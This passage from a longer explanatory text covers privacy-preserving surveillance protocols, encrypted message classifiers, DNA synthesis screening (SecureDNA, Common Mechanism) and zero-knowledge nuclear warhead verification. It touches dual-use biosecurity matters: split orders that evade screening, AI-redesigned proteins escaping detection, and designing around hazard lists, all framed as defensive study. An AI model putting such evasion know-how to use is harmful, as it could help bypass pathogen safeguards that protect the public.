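| 5 | Airline | 5⁷ → 17 | 17³ → 14 |
| 11 | Airline | 11⁷ → 7 | 7³ → 21 |

The entry 5 becomes 14 in either order, because (5³)⁷ and (5⁷)³ are both 5²¹. The police see 14 on both lists and know they have a match. They also see 21, but without the airline's key they can't tell which passenger it stands for. If the airline returns the police's entries in their original order, the police learn which suspect is on the flight, but if it shuffles them first, they learn only how many suspects are on it.

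With numbers this small, the police could try every possible key. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or equivalent mathematics, and nobody is known to be able to work out the keys at that size.

The keys matter because phone numbers and passport numbers are easy to guess. If a company scrambled each phone number with a public formula and shared the results, anyone could scramble all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look up the matches. A secret key prevents this because outsiders cannot scramble the numbers the same way without it.

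### The High Country Bandits

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two masked men, nicknamed the High Country Bandits, who had been robbing rural banks in the American Southwest. A witness had noticed a man talking on a mobile phone near one of the banks before a robbery. According to Gizmodo's *How police caught two bank robbers using Verizon cell phone data*, agents picked the most remote banks, where they expected the fewest other phones. They then obtained "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a given mast during a given period. They did not need a warrant to obtain them.

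The dumps contained about 150,000 phone numbers. In *Privacy in the Dumps*, Lux (2020) reports that two phones were near all four robberies, while a paper by the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford reports that a single phone was near all three banks. By either account the search succeeded, and the FBI used further phone records to reconstruct the robbers' movements. But nearly all of the numbers it had obtained belonged to people who had done nothing except be near a bank. No established procedure held the FBI to account, so the public does not know whether it kept those numbers, investigated any of them or passed them to other agencies.

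Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a protocol that would have revealed only the overlap. A faster version followed in Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*. It divides the work among several government agencies, for instance one from each branch of government:

1. A repository holds the phone numbers from each tower, encrypted under the public keys of all the agencies. This encryption, called ElGamal, adds fresh randomness each time, so the same number looks different on every list and nobody can match entries yet.
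2. The first agency removes its own layer of ElGamal encryption from every entry. It replaces that layer with a lock that uses a temporary key and works like the powers of 3 and 7 above. The agency still can't read the entries, because the other agencies' layers remain.
3. Each of the other agencies does the same in turn. By the end, identical phone numbers have identical locked values.
4. The agencies look for locked values that appear on every list. If there are far more than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can unlock the results.
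5. Otherwise, the agencies together unlock the values that appear on every list, and no others.

On 150,000 entries, the same number as in the Bandits case, the protocol took 10.5 minutes with three agencies, compared with 116.2 minutes for the 2014 version. Both times are short compared with an investigation that lasts days. The agencies learn a little more than the final answer, such as how many phones were near two of the banks but not the third.

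Segal and colleagues also propose that any government process that handles the private information of people who are not suspects must follow published procedures that citizens can challenge. Under this rule, the police may still keep the details of a particular case secret.

American courts have become stricter about location searches since the Bandits case. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from a company, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

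A case in Mississippi bears more directly on private set intersection. In 2025, federal prosecutors investigating gang crimes asked for tower records of only those phones that had connected to at least two towers near the crime scenes. Court Watch reports that the magistrate judge refused because the government would still be searching the data of everyone nearby. In August 2026 a district judge agreed and held that no tower-dump warrant can be constitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) explains that phone companies would have to search all their records to find the overlap, and that the judge held "post facto narrowing" could not justify that search.

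Segal's protocol also processes everyone's records to find the overlap, so this judge would probably have refused it too, even though nobody could have read the other entries. For now the decision binds no other court, and American district courts disagree about whether a tower dump is a search.

### Following a chain of phone calls

Police also look for a suspect's associates through contact chaining, which means checking whom the suspect phoned, whom those people phoned, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search reaches about 900 people at two steps and 27,000 at three. A single busy number can add many more, since everyone who recently phoned the same pizzeria as the suspect is two steps away.

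Segal and colleagues designed a second protocol to limit such searches. The warrant names a target phone number, the maximum number of steps the search may take from it, and a cap on how many contacts a number may have before the search stops going through it. The cap keeps the search from spreading through the pizzeria to all its other callers. Phone companies ignore a request unless every agency has signed it.

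The agencies send the target's encrypted number to the phone company that serves it. The company returns the number encrypted with the agencies' keys, along with a list of the target's contacts, each encrypted so that only that contact's own phone company can read it. The agencies pass these encrypted contacts on to the right companies, which reply in the same way, until the search reaches the permitted distance from the target. The agencies end up with encrypted phone numbers that none of them can read alone. They can then run the intersection protocol to find out whether anyone in the set was also near a crime scene.

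The researchers tested the protocol on the connections among 1.6 million users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. They divided the users among four simulated phone companies, and three simulated agencies conducted the search.

| Locked numbers returned | Running time |
|---|---|
| 937 | 6.86 seconds |
| 27,338 | 109.55 seconds |
| 149,535 | 625.08 seconds |

The phone companies do most of the computing, and their machines needed an average of 58.2 milliseconds of processor time for each number returned. The largest search therefore took nearly two and a half hours of processor time, split among the machines. Without encryption, the same searches never took the companies' processors more than ten seconds in total. Encryption increased the processor time several hundred times, but the result still arrived within minutes.

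The phone companies learn who the target is and which of their own customers are in the locked set. In the basic version of the protocol, the agencies learn which company serves each locked number and how many steps that number is from the target. A slower variant hides from the agencies which company serves each number.

### Testing messages with an encrypted classifier

Neither of these protocols can examine the content of a message. Homomorphic encryption could, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In one such scheme, called Paillier, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. With a very small key, 2 might become 158 and 3 might become 28. A computer with no access to the original numbers or their sum can multiply 158 by 28 and keep the remainder after dividing by 225, which is 149. The key-holder then decrypts 149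 to get 5.

Paillier can add hidden numbers and multiply them by known ones, but it cannot multiply two hidden numbers. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry described the first credible scheme that could carry out any calculation on hidden numbers. Such schemes hide each number with a small random error, or noise, which grows with every operation until the result becomes unreadable. Gentry solved this by running the decryption procedure under a second layer of encryption, which produces a new ciphertext with less noise. This step, called bootstrapping, made long calculations possible but very slow.

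Andrew Trask, who later helped develop the vocabulary of structured transparency, applied the idea to policing in *Safe crime detection* (2017). He proposed training a neural network to recognise signs of crime and then encrypting it, so that it could examine people's data without exposing the data or the network's workings. He built a spam filter as a prototype.

Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues tried a similar system in 2020 on messages about the terrorist group ISIS, in *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*. A government agency would train a classifier on messages from earlier investigations, encrypt it and install it on everyone's devices. The classifier gives each word a weight, and the device adds up the weights in a message to score it. The weights and the score are encrypted, so the sender can't read them. The device sends the score to the agency,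 which decrypts it and applies for a warrant if the score is high enough.

The researchers used about 37,000 messages. The classifier was right 93 per cent of the time with 1,000 features of the text and about 95.5 per cent with 7,000. The harmless messages in the test were also related to ISIS, so these figures are weak evidence of how the classifier would do on ordinary conversation.

The encryption also prevents the sender from checking what the classifier is for. Bowditch and colleagues admit that the agency could add an encrypted function that returns the whole message, and they assume that it would not want to. Even the simple word-weighting formula can be abused. If the agency gives four words the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each word appears at most once, a score of 5 means that the message contains the first and third words and neither of the others. A Paillier score with a 2,048-bit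 key has room for about 2,000 such weights, so the agency could learn which of about 2,000 chosen words someone had used from a single number that looks meaningless to the sender. To prevent this, an independent party would have to inspect the weights before the agency encrypted them.

These experiments are too old to show how long encrypted computation takes now. By 2025 and 2026, that depended mainly on the task, and matching lists was fast. Segal and colleagues suggested that elliptic curves, a more compact form of encryption, could speed up their protocols. A current processor core can do the basic elliptic-curve operation in roughly a tenth of a millisecond or less. At three operations per entry for each of three agencies, one core could match 150,000 phone numbers in a little over two minutes.

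Small image classifiers can now analyse encrypted frames from a live video in real time. But large language models do billions of multiplications for every word they produce, and running one entirely under encryption still takes far more computation than running it on unencrypted data. A government that wanted to use software to interpret everyone's messages would therefore need a great deal of computing power to do it with homomorphic encryption, which is one reason some designs rely on secure enclaves instead.

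### What the mathematics assumes

If everyone follows one of these protocols correctly, the participants learn only the agreed result, anything they can deduce from it, and a few known extras such as the lengths of the lists. This is a much stronger guarantee than a privacy policy because it doesn't depend on staff choosing not to look at the records. But it covers only the calculation, not whether the inputs were true or the question was a good one.

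In the airline example, nothing prevents the police from adding people who are not suspects to their list. If they submitted all 22 possible entries, they would learn every passenger's name while still following the protocol. The airline could also leave a passenger out. Segal and colleagues assume that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. They warn that a rogue agent could break this assumption by altering the phone companies' data to incriminate an innocent person. They suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could help prevent this, but a proof that a phone company encrypted its records correctly would not show that a robber was carrying his own phone.

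The protocols also assume that the people who hold the keys or shares do not pool them. If all the agencies in the Bandits protocol colluded, they could read every number, much as the FBI did. The protection therefore depends on how independent the agencies are, and adding more of them may not help. In the Estonian design, two of the three servers would have belonged to the state, so only the traders' association could have stopped a government that could give orders to both.

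Even with honest participants, a query is useful only if few innocent people fit it. If a region has a million phones, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being near any given robbery, about 100 phones will be near two robberies by coincidence and about one will be near three. There is only a 1 per cent chance that any will be near four. This is why the Bandits search worked so well. It would have worked much worse for two masts on the same commuter road, because the same drivers pass both every day. The protocol would still have hidden everyone outside the overlap, but the overlap might have contained thousands of people.

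### Rebuilding a record one answer at a time

A series of narrow queries can reveal as much as a full copy of the records. In a city with 512 phone masts, police might be allowed to ask only whether a particular phone was near any of a chosen group of masts at a given time. If they ask about half of the masts, either answer leaves 256 possibilities, and a second question leaves 128. After nine questions, they know which mast the phone was using. With 216 questions, they can follow its owner hour by hour for a day, although each answer is only yes or no.

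The same method works on any number that the police can compare with a threshold. Twenty questions like "was the payment larger than this?" are enough to find the exact value of any whole-euro payment up to a million euros. Encryption does not prevent this, because the system is designed to answer each of those questions.

Somebody therefore has to count the questions and refuse some of them. In the Estonian design, the tax board could not have made a long series of queries unnoticed, because the other hosts took part in every calculation and could have blocked it. In the Bandits protocol, each agency can record how often the others request searches and limit how many people they identify under one warrant. But a reviewer who considers each request separately may find nothing wrong with any of the 216 questions, so reviewers need to look at the whole series, and much depends on who approves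 the queries.

These protocols can find only patterns that investigators already know how to describe. Because the robberies had already happened, the FBI could describe the Bandits as people whose phones were near several of the banks that were robbed. Before a first attack, investigators rarely have such a description. Screening DNA orders is more promising, because biologists already know many of the sequences that make a pathogen dangerous. A system called SecureDNA lets a supplier compare an order with a list of those sequences while both stay encrypted.

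## Screening DNA orders without reading them

A researcher who needs a stretch of DNA usually orders it online. She submits a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and a synthesis company builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002 scientists used synthetic DNA to assemble infectious poliovirus, the first virus made this way. They paid more than $10 per letter, or nucleotide, and the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

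Synthesis companies are a chokepoint because they turn a sequence on a computer into physical material. IBBIS's *Continued development of Commec*, a funding request from a Geneva biosecurity organization, argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA or RNA. Screening orders at these companies can stop an attacker before the virus exists, without anyone watching the customer's home or reading her messages.

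Companies began checking orders voluntarily in the late 2000s. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, now screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA, but an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check.

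### Two secrets that conflict

A customer's sequence may be a trade secret, such as the design of an unpatented drug, so customers dislike services that send their orders to another organization's server for checking.

The list of hazardous sequences is sensitive too. Someone who knew exactly which stretches a screener checks could try to design around them. Adding a newly discovered virus to a public list would also reveal that experts consider it a possible weapon.

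It is easy to protect either the list of dangerous sequences or the customers' orders alone. If the list is public, each company can check orders on its own computers, and if customers disclose their orders, whoever holds the list can check them. SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation since late 2022, tries to protect both. Its designers, who include the cryptographers Adi Shamir and Ronald Rivest, described it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026).

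### From an order to an answer

Ordinary screening software checks whether an order resembles a pathogen more than it resembles something harmless, and experts have to settle the unclear cases. Cryptographically scrambled sequences are easy to test for equality but hard to test for resemblance, so SecureDNA looks only for exact matches to short pieces of sequence.

To build the list, the system cuts controlled sequences into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 nucleotides, and cuts the proteins they encode into windows of 20 amino acids. For some windows, it adds as many as ten million variants that would probably still work. It then removes every window or variant that also occurs in an unregulated sequence.

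When an order arrives, software on the provider's computer cuts it up the same way. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 971 overlapping windows of 30. The software has to compare each window with the list without disclosing the window.

A public scrambling formula, or hash, would be as easy to crack here as it was for phone numbers. Adding a secret key would stop outsiders, but if the provider and the database operator both had the key, either could use it to uncover the other's data. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, a group of "keyservers" that hold neither the orders nor the list.

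The provider can use the key without showing the keyservers what it is checking. Suppose a window's hash is 4, the secret key is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, as in the airline example. The provider wants 4⁷, which is 8.

1. The provider picks a random blinding number, say 3, and sends the keyservers 4³, which is 18.
2. The keyservers raise 18 to the power of their key and return 18⁷, which is 6.
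3. The provider removes the blinding by raising 6 to the power of 4, which gives 8. (The 4 undoes the 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, and in this set of numbers raising anything to the power of 12 leaves it unchanged.)

The keyservers received only the number 18, which could also have come from a different window and a different blinding number. The provider got the scrambled value it needed without learning the key.

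No keyserver needs to hold the whole key either. If one had the share 2 and another the share 5, they would return 18² and 18⁵, which are 2 and 3, and the provider could multiply them to get the same 6. The real system splits the key among five keyservers, any three of which can use it together. It changes the key every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three servers within that time.

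The provider sends its scrambled windows to the database, which holds the list scrambled with the same key. Equal values mean a match. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated statement of how many windows it checked and which version of the list it used. If an order matches a publicly known hazard, the provider also sees which part caused the match.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
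|---|---|---|
| Provider | The whole order and the answer | The list |
| Keyservers | Which provider is asking, and how many windows it submits | The windows and the answer |
| Database operator | The order's length, any matches to the list, and possibly whether other orders share a window | The rest of the order, and the list in readable form |

SecureDNA hides an order from the screening service but not from the company that makes the DNA. It protects privacy most with benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, because no outside company sees the sequence.

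### Speed and false alarms

Screening a typical order is faster than loading most web pages. In one demonstration, the system screened 40 million nucleotides in under ten minutes, which cost the customer 61 cents. Baum and colleagues calculate that existing hardware could screen more than four trillion nucleotides a year, enough for projected world demand through 2029. Encryption is practical here because the system performs one simple check, which takes far less computation than running an encrypted language model.

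To measure false alarms, the team screened more than 150,000 sequences that customers in the United States, Europe and China had ordered. It would have recommended denying 0.27 per cent of them. Out of every 100,000 sequences, that means:

| Reason for denial | Sequences per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unique to a controlled or potential pandemic virus | 207 |
| Encodes a toxin, or could make a harmless microbe dangerous | 46 |
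| False alarm | 19 |

The screening produced 30 false alarms, or about one in 5,000 sequences. All came from viruses related to controlled ones, in strains missing from the public database that the designers had used to identify harmless DNA. The 2024 version of the paper had counted no false alarms because it treated close relatives of a hazard as correct matches. The later figure is more useful to scientists who order DNA for work on those relatives.

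The test also produced no false negatives among the controlled sequences it included. This is weaker evidence, because the sample consisted of ordinary orders, and someone planning an attack would try to avoid detection.

SecureDNA can detect dangerous DNA, but someone else has to judge whether the customer should have it, because even a correct alarm reveals little about the customer. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests for controlled DNA and about four wrongful denials worldwide each day. Nearly everyone the system stops will therefore be a scientist with a good reason for the order. An alert from Garfinkel's sniffer dog is easier to act on, since few people have a good reason to carry a bomb.

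### Orders split among several companies

Even a company that screens perfectly sees only its own orders. In a test that both Zakaria and Baum cite, researchers posing as a fictitious organization ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. Together, the pieces were enough to reconstruct the virus, but no provider could tell what the others were sending.

If most DNA providers used SecureDNA, it could detect a controlled sequence being ordered in pieces from several of them. Its database can record which pieces have been ordered and from which providers, without identifying customers. If the pieces begin to add up to a whole virus, the system can warn the providers or the police, and the providers can demand proof of authorization before shipping the rest.

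This means the system retains more information than the sniffer dog, which keeps no record of the bags it has smelled. Baum and colleagues also suggest storing the scrambled form of every order and dividing the old keys among trusted authorities, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace the DNA used in an attack, but the same keys could expose many innocent customers' designs. The stored keys would carry the same kind of risk as Bostrom's home cameras, but to trade secrets rather than private life.

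### Testing the software

SecureDNA's designers had mathematical proofs that the cryptography stays secure even if some keyservers cheat. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined the software around it in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). The written descriptions were too vague to analyse, so they worked out the protocol partly from its 64,000 lines of code. They then modelled it in a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network.

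Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in the login step, where the provider and the server are supposed to confirm each other's identity. The server could not be sure who was connecting, although the provider could be sure which server it had reached. A corrupt keyserver could therefore pass a provider's login on to an honest keyserver, pose as that provider, and use the provider's query allowance to probe the list of hazards. The researchers built a working demonstration of the attack.

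This happened because the provider's signed reply did not specify which server it was meant for. A similar mistake in a well-known login protocol from 1978 went unnoticed for 17 years. The fix took about five lines of code, and the same program found no attack on the corrected design. SecureDNA adopted the fix in version 1.1.0.

A second weakness was that nothing tied the database's answer to the query. The current software does not let a provider reconnect within the same encrypted session, but if a later version did, an attacker might be able to swap a "denied" for an "accepted". Version 1.1.0 also offers an optional mode in which the database signs its answer together with a fingerprint of the query.

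Sherman and colleagues rate the login attack as low risk, because the attacker must first corrupt a server or trick a provider into trusting a false one. Their findings about query limits may matter more in the long run. Providers could set their own limits in the software, and the SecureDNA team said its main defence against probing was monitoring by staff and by unpublished software. This monitoring is the part of the system that outsiders are least able to check, and Sherman and colleagues warn that it is expensive and hard to keep up for years.

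### A screening tool with a public list

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers a free tool, the Common Mechanism, that does not keep its screening list secret. Wheeler et al. (2024), in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, present it as a basic capability that more providers worldwide could adopt. Companies run it on their own computers and send nothing to IBBIS, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

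IBBIS's *commec-databases* lists four scans. The first compares an order with IBBIS's own collection of dangerous sequences. The next two compare it with large public databases of proteins and DNA to find matches to regulated organisms. The last looks for harmless explanations of a match.

| | SecureDNA | Common Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison happens | On outside servers, in scrambled form | On the provider's computers |
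| Who can read the list | Its curators | Anyone |
| Shortest sequence checked | 30 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Method | Exact matches to chosen windows | Similarity to known sequences |
| Orders split among companies | Detectable if most providers take part | Not detectable by one company alone |
| Reported false alarms | About 1 in 5,000 | Under 2 per cent |

The false-alarm figures come from different tests and may count different things, so they don't show that one tool is a hundred times better.

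The open tool protects orders without cryptography because they never leave the company that has to read them anyway. Scientists can inspect the list and object to mistakes, but an attacker can inspect it too, and can privately test a design as often as they like.

The value of hiding the hazard list depends on how secret the hazards are. In 2024 every entry in SecureDNA's database was a publicly known hazard. Partly for this reason, its team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, except for the few newly discovered threats. Secrecy also hides which variants of a known pathogen the system checks. For most familiar pathogens, a public list gives away fairly little. The case for SecureDNA rests more on new threats, disguised sequences and split orders, and on benchtop machines whose owners want privacy but cannot be trusted to do their own screening.

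### Proteins redesigned by AI

Both tools start from known hazards. AI models can now change much of a protein's sequence while preserving its function. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on whether screening software would detect the altered versions.

*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that, in every case, at least one screening system initially failed to flag AI-generated variants. After the researchers developed a patch, the software flagged 97 per cent of them.

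A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched tools on shorter fragments of such proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper still recommends developing new methods because the design models keep improving.

The patch gained time, largely because researchers found the problem before any attacker was known to have used it. But the 97 per cent figure is an average over the variants in a test, and it doesn't show how well the software would do against later models. Baum and colleagues expect newly designed proteins to gradually undermine SecureDNA as well. Neither a public nor a secret list can include a hazard that resembles nothing known.

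### What the law requires

Screening law has been changing quickly, and most of it is not yet in force.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Whose orders it covers | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
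| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All orders from businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Would have to include screening |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | None, because compliance is voluntary | Included in the voluntary guidance |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that also depended on federal funding. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against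 the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many of these buyers will use suppliers that screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has no duty to screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, but neither had become law by mid-November.

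Orders shorter than 50 nucleotides also fall outside the requirement, even though laboratories can join short pieces into longer ones. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, criticised this limit while welcoming the policy as a start. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy applies only to new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

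The European proposal is broader. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), it would bind businesses whoever their customers are, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins also expect American rules to have influence abroad, because buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. A foreign company that wants those customers may find it simplest to screen all its orders, but the American rules would not affect companies that sell only elsewhere.

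### The people behind the list

According to the 2024 paper, "by design, no one" knows the readable list of hazards. Sherman and colleagues, however, describe a curator who fills the list and can read it. The 2026 paper claims only that no single party needs to know the whole list, and suggests that governments might one day screen for threats they have not publicly acknowledged.

Such entries would be hard to challenge. An official could add part of a rival country's vaccine and learn when a company ordered it. SecureDNA offers some protection because its answer goes back to the provider, and a customer whose harmless order is denied will probably complain. With the encrypted message classifier described earlier, by contrast, only the government could read the result. Even with SecureDNA, though, a dishonest database operator working with the curator could record the match and still return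 "accepted". Phone scanners that use hidden lists of forbidden images have the same problem.

One remedy would be to publish every entry that comes from a public control list and have reviewers from several countries inspect the few that must stay secret. The American policy makes NIST responsible for the list of sequences of concern. That gives the public an agency to hold accountable, but also lets one government decide what American suppliers must screen for.

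Secrecy may also extend to how well companies screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" as one of the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field. This means a bad actor should not be able to find out easily which providers might let an order through. That makes sense for security, but it also makes it hard for the public to find out which companies are failing.

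Scientists who need dangerous DNA for a vaccine can get it through SecureDNA's screen by attaching an exemption token to the order. The SecureDNA Foundation certifies national biosafety authorities, which certify local biosafety officers, who approve particular laboratories for particular pathogens. When an exempted order contains a publicly known hazard, the system also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. One careless officer could approve the wrong person, though these notifications would give colleagues a chance to notice. A scientist at an institution without a biosafety officer would need someone else to vouch for her.

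The Foundation has a great deal of power in this arrangement. Sherman and colleagues identify it as the system's single root of trust because it generates the secret key, issues the top-level certificates and distributes the software. Baum and colleagues report that the five keyservers are in different geographic zones, which protects the service if one goes down. Distance would not stop the Foundation from misusing the key. To prevent misuse, at least three servers would have to belong to organizations that could refuse the Foundation's instructions.

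A "denied" result from SecureDNA is advice to a synthesis company but final for a benchtop machine. The company decides whether to call the customer, ask for documents or refuse the order. Under the American policy, approved screeners must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they cannot resolve. If screeners reported every order that SecureDNA would deny, nearly all the reports would concern legitimate scientists, and about 7 per cent would be outright false alarms. NIST still has to standardize the reporting procedures.

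An FBI agent would learn from SecureDNA's records which company had received a suspicious order, but not which customer had placed it. The agent would have to ask the company, which has read the order in full and must keep its records for at least eight years.

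## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

A DNA company can check an order by reading it, but other owners of dangerous things cannot let an inspector look at what they have. A state won't show foreigners the inside of a nuclear warhead, and an AI company won't give a rival's government its model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could let such owners show that they are obeying a rule without revealing the secret.

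### Proving that two cups are equal

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each holds 30. Before Bob arrives, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket.

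A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover passes, as Alice does whenever the cups are equal. Soundness means that a dishonest prover almost always fails. If the second cup holds only 20 marbles, Alice can put 80 in one of the buckets to make up the difference, but she passes only if Bob pairs that bucket with that cup. Otherwise he counts 110 and 90. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true. Bob knew beforehand that an honest game would end with 100 marbles in each bucket, so he can't work out from that result that each cup held 30.

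If Alice is cheating, she therefore has an even chance of passing one round. If she has to prepare new buckets each time and can't predict Bob's choices, her chance of passing ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Her chance of passing twenty is less than one in a million.

The same trick works with numbers. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes a version that uses square roots. Suppose Alice claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her number is 10. She picks a random number, say 6, and sends Bob two values: 36, which is 6², and 58, which is the remainder when 36 × 23 is divided by 77. Bob picks one and asks for its square root, so she answers either 6 or 60. Neither answer alone reveals the 10, but if Bob had both he could find it by dividing 60 by 6. Someone who didn't know the 10 could prepare an answer to one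 of the questions but not to both. Real systems use much larger numbers so that Bob can't find the roots himself. Most also replace his choices with a public scrambling formula, which lets Alice publish a single proof that anyone can check.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed warheads, which inspectors can track through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage. Inspectors would then have to tell real warheads from fakes, because a state could otherwise dismantle fakes and hide the real ones. An image made by passing neutrons through a warhead would help show whether it is real, but it would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

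Older proposals put a computer between the detector and the inspector, which would analyse the image and switch on a green or red light. The host could rig such a computer to approve fakes, and the inspector could bug it to steal the image. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method in which nobody ever records the image during an inspection:

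1. The host and the inspector agree on a reference warhead, such as one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile.
2. The host secretly preloads sets of neutron detectors with the complement of the expected reading. If a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the beam and 500 through a genuine warhead, the host preloads it with 700.
3. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under inspection.
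4. A beam of fast neutrons passes through each item and adds to the counts.
5. The inspector reads the detectors. A genuine item gives a flat result of about 1,200 everywhere. A fake that lets 650 neutrons through at that spot gives 1,350.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so the host can add some in advance. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with.

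Neutron counts vary randomly, and this variation could reveal the secret. If the host added exactly 700 bubbles every time, the total would vary only as much as a count of 500 does, and an inspector who saw enough repeats could work out the 500. The host therefore uses neutrons to make the preloaded bubbles too, so their number also varies randomly and the total varies just as it would with nothing in the beam.

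In computer simulations, the method could detect that someone had removed the tungsten from a standard test object or replaced it with lead. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) added simulations in which a slower beam could distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a lower grade.

### A test with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built the apparatus at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. They placed seven preloaded detectors behind it and added up the counts from ten exposures, aiming for a total of 1,191 bubbles in each position. They then tested a matching pattern and four fakes.

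The last column below gives the probability that a genuine item would produce a result at least as uneven as the one they saw.

| Item | Unevenness score (about 7 expected if genuine) | Probability if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pattern | 6.6 | 47 per cent |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
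| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3 per cent |

Three of the fakes were obvious, but the aluminium substitution was borderline. A rule that rejected any result with a probability below 5 per cent would have caught it, but would also reject one genuine item in twenty. A 1 per cent rule would have missed it. More bubbles or repeated tests would better distinguish genuine items from fakes.

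Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a host could escape by preparing matching preloads for its fakes. With *n* items including the reference, the chance is at most 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*), where β is the chance that noise lets a mismatched item pass. With ten items and a β of 0.1, a host with nine fakes escapes up to 19 per cent of the time. Three independent rounds would cut this to about 0.7 per cent.

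The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle rather than a working inspection system. Marleau and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had already pointed out several problems. Repetition is quick on a computer, but each measurement of a real warhead could take tens of minutes to hours. Mistakes also reveal secrets. If the host places a warhead slightly out of line, its edges show up in the result, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload. The risk of exposure discourages cheating, since a host who presents a fake may reveal the design of the real warhead, but honest hosts who make mistakes face the same risk.

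Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors on film and leaving the film undeveloped while the host checks the detectors in private. If the host finds no leak, the inspector can read the detectors and compare them with the photographs to make sure the host hasn't altered anything.

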